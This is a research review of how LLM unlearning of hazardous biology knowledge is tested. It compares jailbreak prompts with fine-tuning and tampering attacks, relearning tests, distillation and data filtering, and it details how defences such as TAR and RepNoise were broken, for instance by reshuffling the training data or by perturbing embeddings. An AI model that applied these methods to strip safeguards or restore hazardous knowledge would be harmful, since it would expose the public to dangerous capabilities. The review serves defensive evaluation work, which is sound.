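All 65 models descend from one base model, and the eight checkpoints from each method are stages of a single training run. An attack can restore only what has been unlearned, which is little at early checkpoints and more at later ones. Prompt and tampering results could therefore rise together simply because unlearning had progressed.

Che and colleagues partly offset this by giving more weight to models with a high unlearning score:

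unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (largest possible fall in WMDP-Bio score)

The circuit-breaker model lost 44 of the 45 points between the original score and guessing, and one point of general ability, so it scores (44 − 1)/45 = 0.96. The original model scores 0. Weighting by this score reduces the influence of early checkpoints and of methods that damaged the model. TAR's best checkpoint scored 0.09 and gradient difference's 0.17, because both had difficulty producing fluent text. The weighting is sensible for learning about models that somebody might deploy, but it makes the correlations depend mainly on six methods.

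Che and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not independent and don't use their p-values as formal tests. The same problem affects the count of 64 out of 65. If the models were independent, one exception in 65 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of such models are exceptions. If each unlearning method counts only once, eight successes out of eight are compatible with up to 31% of new methods being exceptions.

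The estimate was also conservative only relative to the prompts Che and colleagues tried. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each request, but here it had to find one addition that worked for all questions, which probably weakened it. They also left out translated prompts and prompts containing many examples, because these consistently failed in their setting.

A second experiment tested jailbreaks on nine publicly available versions of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of five prompt attacks on eight of the nine, but nine models were too few to show any clear correlation between fine-tuning and prompt attack results. Che and colleagues then tried Cascade, a commercial program that attacks over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's, but tampering did not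 generally do better. Human attackers can also use several turns, so a tester can't assume that fine-tuning gives an upper limit on what attacks through conversation can achieve.

Ordinary prompt attacks beat fine-tuning on only one of these models, the one trained to comply. They had also beaten it on the original Llama model in the biology experiment. In both cases, fine-tuning had little or nothing to undo. Fine-tuning therefore seems to give conservative estimates only where earlier training has suppressed a behavior or capability.

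The subject matter may also limit the result. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biology skills correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, most tampering results on WMDP-Bio predicted little about scores on the institute's test. The exceptions were again pruning and benign fine-tuning.

The main comparison used multiple-choice scores for both kinds of attack, which is fair between them but may not reflect what a user could obtain. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 methods to the same Llama model and tested the resulting models on written answers as well. A second model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, the ELM version's 38%, the circuit-breaker version's 18% and the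 TAR version's never. Che and colleagues' versions of those three methods had scored similarly on multiple choice before any attack, between 24% and 28%.

### Evidence from other experiments

Fan and colleagues also came closest to replicating Che and colleagues' work, but they disagree about which kind of fine-tuning best predicts robustness to prompt attacks. They attacked their models with an improved version of GCG, a prompt attack, and with fine-tuning on either the hazardous text or unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Robustness to the prompt attack tracked robustness to fine-tuning on hazardous text more closely than robustness to unrelated fine-tuning. Their explanation is that the prompt attack and fine-tuning on hazardous text both use material from the forgotten subject to search for the worst case.

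Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Fan and colleagues used one prompt attack and one model per method. Their unrelated fine-tuning used about 8,000 examples, compared with 400 in Che and colleagues' benign attack. Che and colleagues also compared gains, while Fan and colleagues compared scores after the attacks, so a method that had made its model forget less to begin with would look weak against every attack.

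On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, Fan and colleagues compared RMU with NPO, a method that trains the model to make hazardous text less likely. RMU looked more robust after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, scoring 32% to 36% while NPO scored 53% to 70%. Fine-tuning on hazardous text reversed the order, with RMU at 79% and NPO at 69%. They didn't run the prompt attack on these models, so we don't know which order its results would have matched. No fine-tuning attack is yet known to reliably rank unlearned models as prompts would.

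The conservative result has fared better. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried simple changes to the WMDP-Bio questions on models from the same eight unlearning methods. They turned questions into poems or conversations, translated them, and put irrelevant text in front of them. Irrelevant text in Hindi raised an ELM model to 57.3%. Che and colleagues' best prompt had brought their ELM model only to 38%, so they had apparently missed a serious weakness that anyone could exploit by typing. Their tampering attacks had reached 71%, which would have covered it. (Jang and colleagues got the 57.3% on a different base model, Zephyr-7B, so the comparison is loose.)

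None of the other seven methods showed a comparable weakness to these prompts, although tampering had broken six of them. Similarly, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that reworded questions, a jailbreak and worked examples all failed to restore knowledge to an unlearned version of Yi-6B, in conditions where further training can restore it. Either the tampering results wrongly suggested that prompt attacks would work on these models, or a better prompt exists that nobody has found.

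Experiments on refusals show more clearly that ranking and overestimating are separate abilities. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, ran several attacks on six models with the same 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts. I-GCG is a prompt attack. LatentFusion blends the activations for a harmful request with those for a similar harmless one, and RefusalCones removes an internal signal associated with refusing.

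| Model | No attack | I-GCG | LatentFusion | RefusalCones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 44 | 9 | 92 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 65 | 49 | 96 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 77 | 68 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 78 | 59 | 94 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| Mistral-7B | 99 | 95 | 85 | 89 |

LatentFusion did worse than the prompt attack on five of the six models but ranked them in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.89). RefusalCones did better than the prompt attack on five of the six, but its ranking was unrelated to the prompt attack's (−0.03). It did worse only on Mistral-7B, which complied with 99% of the requests without any attack and so had almost no refusals to remove. Dubey and colleagues' own attack, which adds random noise to the embeddings and makes extra attempts where needed, reached 100% on every model, so it is as conservative as a test can be but cannot rank the models.

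More thorough tampering also tends to push models' scores closer together. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine tampering attacks on 21 models, searching 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result was above 0.74. They ran no prompt attacks, but scores confined to roughly the top quarter of the scale leave little room to predict differences between models.

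A good ranking doesn't require a strong attacker. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 models from several families with 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any prompt worked. They checked how well three tests that need little compute predicted the results. The first was an embedding attack, the second wrote the first words of the model's answer for it, and the third made the harmful request once with no attack.

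The plain request ranked models from different families best, with a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two. It succeeded less than 5% of the time except on very weak models, so it greatly underestimated what the full set of prompt attacks could do. It also needs a fairly large number of requests. With fewer than 50, many robust models never fail, so it can't distinguish them, and the embedding attack ranked them better. The plain request took about one second per request when run in batches, and the embedding attack took about five, compared with almost half an hour for the full set of prompt attacks.

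These results concern refusals, and a model that occasionally complies without an adversarial prompt can probably be made to comply more often with one. Plain questions may be less informative about unlearning, since the unlearned models in the biology experiment all scored close to chance before they were attacked.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found a related link across attacks rather than across models: jailbreaks that work better as prompts also tend to do more damage when used in fine-tuning. They caution that they had few data points.

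### Using the result for a model behind an interface

In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Stephen Casper (2025), one of Che's co-authors, recommends that cautious evaluators use fine-tuning to estimate how vulnerable even a closed model might be to prompt attacks. Casper also argues that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a closed model's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.

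The evidence supports the recommendation to evaluators, as long as they treat the estimate as a warning and also run strong prompt attacks. In the ELM case, for example, weak prompt attacks understated a weakness that fine-tuning revealed more fully.

The safety case depends on models that pass the fine-tuning test, and Che and colleagues had almost none. Only the TAR model came close to passing. At most one of nine fine-tuning settings raised its score by more than ten points, and the best prompt raised it by one point, as Casper's argument would predict. But TAR had damaged the model so badly that prompts may have failed because the model had little ability left to draw out. A convincing test would need several models that resist fine-tuning and still work well, and prompt attackers at least as good as Cascade.

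## Relearning tests for unlearning

Fine-tuning tests fairly directly whether knowledge is gone from a model, though it is an indirect way to find out what prompts can make the model do.

In *SoK*, a review of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by their goal. Some try to remove knowledge from the weights, while others try only to suppress it, so that the model behaves as if it had forgotten. RMU is in the second group, although Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge. Recent findings suggest that many methods in the first group also only suppress knowledge. Ren and colleagues point out that a privacy law may require removal, whereas suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers.

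### What removal means

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and in which a developer trains the same model and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

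I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If two answers are equally likely, I is 1 bit when the weights settle the answer and 0 when they reveal nothing. An attacker who could read off the right answer 75% of the time would prove that at least 0.19 bits remained.

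Nobody can calculate I for a real language model, because that would mean training it many times on different versions of the facts. An attack gives only a lower bound on I. The definition is also strict, since it counts information that nobody could extract in practice. It only makes sense for facts that people can't guess, and even a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is helps someone guess when it was founded, because it rules out the Middle Ages.

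### The trouble with plain relearning

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the model on the forgotten facts and measures how quickly they return. But any working model can learn a fact from text that states it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for every unlearning method it tested on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the model recovered the knowledge after enough passes through the training data. The training data for its strongest attack included the forgotten examples, so a model that had never seen them would presumably have learned them too.

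Relearning speed could still be informative, but only with a baseline. If the facts come back after 50 steps, the tester needs to know how many steps a model that lacks them would take to learn them. Deeb and Roger found no reliable baseline in earlier work. Some defences also deliberately slow fine-tuning, which can make the facts look removed when they are still there.

Training on related facts instead can still give a model clues. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had never been trained on facts about those authors, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

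### Retraining on some facts and scoring others

Deeb and Roger's remedy is to use facts that reveal nothing about one another:

1. Collect independent facts that the model knows, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Split them at random into a large group T and a small group V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

For example, suppose a model has learned the birth years of ten invented people. After unlearning, the tester trains it on eight of them, including "Aidan Li was born in 1965", and then asks when Alla Nelles, one of the other two, was born. The eight birth years provide no information about hers, so if the model correctly answers 1936, that year must still have been in its weights. The training could have undone a general tendency to withhold birth years.

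With 157 four-way questions in V, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments, invented results might look like this:

| Model | Correct before training on T | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 150 |
| Unlearned, facts hidden | 45 | 140 |
| Unlearned, facts removed | 40 | 42 |
| Never learned the facts | 39 | 41 |

Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Here the rate is 140/150, or 93%, for the hidden facts and 42/150, or 28%, for the removed ones. The second rate is above zero because guessing alone would get about 39 questions right. Subtracting 39 from the numerator and denominator of each fraction gives 91% and 3%, which are easier to interpret.

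Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on every wrong answer to each question. They kept versions whose accuracy on other material had fallen by no more than 5%. Three sets of facts came from the model's original training: the years of 20th-century events, general-knowledge questions from unrelated subjects, and part of WMDP. They cut WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 because many overlapped; for example, two were about the same program in a 2014 Jeep.

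For these facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Correcting for guessing lowers this figure, but most of the knowledge still came back. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 56%, which is about 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Weak unlearning doesn't fully explain RMU's failure. On the event years, Deeb and Roger applied it so aggressively that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge.

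The fourth set consisted of random birth years for random names, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. The same retraining on a control model that had never learned the birth years gave a best score of 31.2%. That was the best result across six learning rates, with the score checked after each of six passes through the data, so a best score slightly above 25% is about what luck would produce. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate under 35% is little or no evidence that the knowledge survived.

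Some models come close to passing, so the test isn't saturated. The result is also a warning about benchmarks such as TOFU, where researchers teach a model invented facts and then remove them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, a method could do well on TOFU but fail to remove knowledge from the original training. But they tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

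The method also depends heavily on the facts being independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods.

### Knowledge hidden on purpose

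Deeb and Roger also built a positive control. They taught a model the birth years while freezing the second half of its layers, so that it had to store them in the first half. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second. The first half had not changed, so the facts were still in the model.

To make the hiding selective, they trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birth years. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden facts and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on T then raised accuracy on the hidden facts to 83%. The test therefore detected the hidden knowledge, but they had used the same half of the layers to hide every fact, which may have made the facts easy to recover together. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result extends to knowledge that becomes hidden more naturally.

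They can also describe a case they expect to defeat the test. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, a model that learned to reveal the facts in T might still not reveal those in V, and it could pass with all its knowledge intact. The test also needs a supply of independent facts, so it can't measure a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

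A damaged model can also pass a relearning test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it, but very little for some other versions whose general behaviour had already collapsed. A relearning score therefore means little without a check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

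A model can fail a relearning test and still be safe enough if users can only prompt it. Deeb and Roger accept this, but they prefer to test whether the information has been removed, because resistance to prompts is hard to measure and testers tend to overestimate it.

### Relearning from public text

Deeb and Roger's attacker knows most of the forgotten facts, while the attacker in Hu, Fu and colleagues' *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) has only public information. Hu, Fu and colleagues picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the subjects mentioned, and had GPT-4 write general background on those subjects. Then they fine-tuned unlearned models on this background and asked them 70 questions without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10.

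In one case, the average score of a model trained with gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, rose from 1.27 to 6.2. In another set of runs, the original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and the background text then raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

The background text may have leaked some answers. GPT-4 saw each of the 15 questions before writing about it, was told not to include the answer, and also checked the result. Hu and colleagues controlled for leakage better in their other experiments by training models that had never learned the material on the same relearning text. The text didn't help these models at all with TOFU or with a passage from a Harry Potter book. The hazardous questions had no such control, and it would have been hard to find a capable model that knew no biology.

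Leaks about those 15 questions can't explain the whole result, though. Even if all 15 were among the 70 and the text raised each one's score to a perfect 10, one of the Zephyr models would have gone from 1.67 to at most 3.6. It reached 5.2, so the text must have helped with questions it was not written for.

It is harder to say how much of that help was knowledge. Gradient ascent had left the models producing gibberish, so training on any fluent English might have raised their scores by making them coherent again. The judge was also lenient, giving 8 out of 10 to an answer in which the original model misread the abbreviated name of a virus. Multiple-choice accuracy is firmer evidence. It rose from 24.67% to 47.79% with the background text in English and to 43.76% with German text, but only to 25.05% with gibberish. Ordinary prose about an unrelated subject would have been a more useful comparison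 than gibberish.

Other experiments have made a similar comparison. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* restored nearly all of the biology knowledge by training on generic web text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that, in models unlearned with methods related to RMU, training on WMDP's cybersecurity material recovered forgotten biology, and vice versa. Cybersecurity material doesn't teach biology, so most of the recovered biology must still have been in the weights. But in the same experiments, training on samples unrelated to the forgotten material did not restore it.

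Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the relearning text matters more than its subject. When they trained equally on each text and counted the best result at any step, text closer to the forgotten topic lost most of the advantage that earlier researchers had reported. Those researchers had trained for more steps on some texts than on others. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler recovered about as much as descriptions of the characters.

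Yoon and colleagues then made models forget the full names of ten TOFU authors. They retrained the models either on other facts about those authors or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. In one setting, retraining on the facts recovered no names even after many steps, while retraining on the similarly worded questions recovered them in only a few. The questions could not have leaked the answers, because they were about other people. Retraining on them probably undid a learned habit of not completing sentences of that form, much as training on T is supposed to do.

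Hu and colleagues offer a related explanation based on an experiment with lists of first names. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it forget the names, and then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in each list, and in none when it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had left the link between them, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

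### Comparing with a model that never had the data

A plain relearning test is more useful if the tester has a model that never learned the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained such models, which they call oracles. They trained one ordinary model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and its oracle on the English alone. In another pair, only the ordinary model's training data included multiplication and division. These are skills, which Deeb and Roger's method doesn't work for.

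Lee and colleagues then used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. The oracle was the teacher, and the students were the bilingual model and a new model with random weights. Both students learned to match the oracle almost perfectly on English and Korean text so, judged by its outputs on that text, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean.

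Next, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean. The new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle, while the bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. This is good evidence that relearning speed can reveal something ordinary outputs don't. It also means that a model can imitate ignorance perfectly, which is roughly what many unlearning methods aim for, and still have the skill in its weights.

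The experiment suggested that a developer could remove a skill by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the result into a new model with random weights, which can learn only from the teacher's outputs. In some cases, these students relearned the skill almost as slowly as an oracle. They did less well when the teacher had unlearned the skill poorly. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% after a better method, and the RMU teacher's student was less robust.

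Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. It replaces the unlearned weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value before the noise goes in. A larger α generally made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

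The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, which they had not trained themselves. This slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had similar trade-offs. They attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the arithmetic and Korean results carry over to a large model. There was also no oracle for Gemma, so the WMDP results can show which methods slow relearning more, but not whether the knowledge is gone.

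### Why relearning is easy

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a reason by applying principal component analysis to the activations that the forgotten material produces in Llama-3.1-8B. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and the rest is spread thinly over many minor components.

Unlearning mostly changed the activations along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along minor components were much more durable. With some simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along component k:

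recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps (not the group of facts), and c is a constant. If c · σₖ² · T is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses only 3%.

The dominant components reflect what the forgotten examples have in common. This would explain why training on some forgotten facts brings back others, and perhaps why Yoon and colleagues found that similar wording helps relearning.

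Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed minor-component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested MCU by retraining on T. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates rather than the activations. The table shows their results for hazardous biology, where they started from MLP Breaking, a method that disrupts the outputs of certain layers.

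| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Biology score before retraining on T | After | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last version scores close to random guessing even after retraining, and it has lost almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU made little difference by itself, and the 3.3 points it added to CIR are within the margin of error of about 5.5 points that Deeb and Roger gave for their own tests. MCU helped more on cybersecurity, where it lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%. Subtracting the same number of random components gave 37.6%, so it seems to matter which components the method avoids.

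But low scores after retraining on T don't show that these methods remove knowledge. Xiao and colleagues say that minor components hold information specific to individual examples, and argue that an attacker can't reliably restore them because the corrections for different examples cancel out. A method that works on such components might be hiding each fact separately, which is the case Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss. One could check this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the facts in V themselves and comparing how quickly it learns them with how quickly a model that never knew them does, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean. If the unlearned model learned much faster, the facts were probably still there.

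### From relearning scores to prompts

For a model that people can only prompt, a relearning score is useful if it predicts what prompting will recover. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* allows a small comparison because it tested both prompting and fine-tuning on the same four models. The prompts included rewordings, translations and worked examples from other subjects. The fine-tuning ran for 1,000 steps on generic web text.

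| Model and method | Original WMDP-Bio score | After unlearning | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

The unlearned models scored below 25% because they often gave no usable answer, which counted as wrong. Fine-tuning restored all four almost completely, so no one could have predicted from those results that prompts would work best on the Llama model with LLMU. That was the only model on which the best prompt did clearly better than guessing. However, the prompts were simple, and a determined attacker might have recovered more from any of the four.

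More recent work has not settled the matter. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models without retraining. They sampled answers at random, repeated the key words of a question, or stored the weights at lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. They also tested for forgotten facts indirectly, for example by asking which continent someone's country of citizenship was in instead of asking for the country. One method cut a Llama model's accuracy by 63.5% on questions that required following a chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They found all six methods vulnerable, but didn't compare these results with relearning scores.

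No 2026 experiment appears to have made that comparison directly. Xiao and colleagues tested only relearning and left jailbreaks to future work. Their models would suit the comparison well because their biology scores after retraining range from 26% to 59%, whereas the four models above all recovered almost fully. If strong prompt attacks recovered more from the high-scoring models than from the low-scoring ones, developers could use relearning scores to help predict how vulnerable a model is to prompts. If the attacks recovered equally little from all of them, a high relearning score would be a false alarm for a model that users can only prompt through a website.

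## Open-weight models, where tampering is a realistic threat

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker who tampers with them is a realistic adversary. The same applies to a private model once somebody steals its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that fine-tuning is a threat to most commercial models too, because their providers sell it as a service. Researchers have removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo that way.

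If fine-tuning breaks an open-weight model in a test, a realistic attacker can break it the same way. It is still hard to show that a model can withstand tampering, because attackers have years to try and can use methods that didn't exist when the model was released. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what anyone does with them.

The source of the knowledge also matters less for open-weight models. In a test of unlearning, fine-tuning on biology papers is suspect because it might teach the model the missing facts. But someone who wants a dangerous model doesn't care whether fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge or added new knowledge. A useful claim about an open-weight model is therefore about how much data, computing power and skill an attacker would need.

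### How much to grant the attacker

Every model would fail a test that put no limit on the attacker's budget, because a rich enough attacker could train a new model from scratch. A safeguard is therefore only useful up to the cost of doing so, a point made in the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set their limit just below that cost when they tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend over a million dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

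Tests of defences usually give the attacker much less to work with. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than in any comparable work they found. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and, according to the forum post, cost about $200.

The number of steps is a poor measure of effort, because steps differ in size. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) ran attacks of only 1,000 steps, but with 64 examples per step. The attack with ten times as many steps used 16 examples per step, so it processed only 2.5 times as many examples.

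O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone who can run a hundred steps has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars, though their own attacker got 24,453 relevant documents for free.

Computing also gets cheaper over time. The forum post assumes that each year hardware improves 1.4-fold for the same money and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined 4.2-fold improvement. At that rate, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years must cost about $740,000 to break today. This probably overstates the problem for a model already released, since better ways of training new models don't necessarily make an old one cheaper to retrain. With hardware progress alone, the figure is about $27,000, which is still more than a hundred times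 $200. Attackers also need less skill as they become able to leave more of the engineering to AI agents.

### Defences that fail cheaper attacks

A budget limits attackers' resources, but they can still choose an attack within that budget that the tester never tried. TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, illustrates this problem. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to prove robust under the paper's own rigorous testing.

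Qi and colleagues repeated three of the published fine-tuning attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning. The original results fell within the range of the repeats, so they were not mistakes, but the original testers had made too few attempts, and an attacker needs only one success. The original tests of RepNoise did not shuffle the training examples, and shuffling alone broke it completely in some runs.

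TAR had stopped some attacks by making the attacker's training unstable at the start, and a slightly different training schedule avoided this instability. The original paper had reported that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but its claims did not stress this. An early version of the TAR model revealed knowledge even without tampering. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its written answers.

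In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. In one experiment, the TAR defense lowered the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 50.4%, but one of these simpler attacks succeeded on 83% of the requests.

The size of that gap depends on the set-up. In another experiment with the same base model and benchmark, the cheaper attack succeeded on 26% of requests against TAR and 73% against SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 settings worked. With a single setting chosen in advance, the rates were 6% for TAR and 58% for SEAM, so only SEAM was easy to break in one attempt.

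A model that resists fine-tuning may still fail against simpler attacks, even though fine-tuning can change any weight. In the first experiment, TAR resisted fine-tuning better than it resisted simpler attacks. This is an example of hardness inversion, a sign that the testers missed the best fine-tuning attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources.

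Qi and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what the tests covered, and compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could likewise specify the kinds of modification, the data and the number of attempts. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which helps show how much training an attacker needs. The comparison with safes is limited because an attacker who has downloaded a model can work on it without interruption, while a burglar may have to leave after 15 minutes.

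### Models that never learned the biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the hazardous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

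The filtered models resisted the full 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, whereas several hundred steps are usually enough to undo defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly defeated circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. We would expect this if the filtered models had almost no hidden knowledge to recover, so that an attacker had to teach them the subject.

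It is less clear how far the result extends to other models. Even the unfiltered model scored only 53% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model of similar size. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they might relearn the biology from less text. The forum post reports finding no published measurements of how resistance changes with model size.

Some developers have cited pretraining data filtering as a reason they can safely release their weights. The UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of filtering on open-weight models trained on protein data, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

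Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing worked examples.

### A false alarm in the multiple-choice scores

In one attack on the filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise a disturbance to the models' activations, then tested it on other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, but it failed on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test.

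In the fill-in-the-blank version, the prompt contains the question but not the four options, so the model cannot compare them for clues. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

WMDP-Bio contains many such clues. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues had therefore already dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, which left 868.

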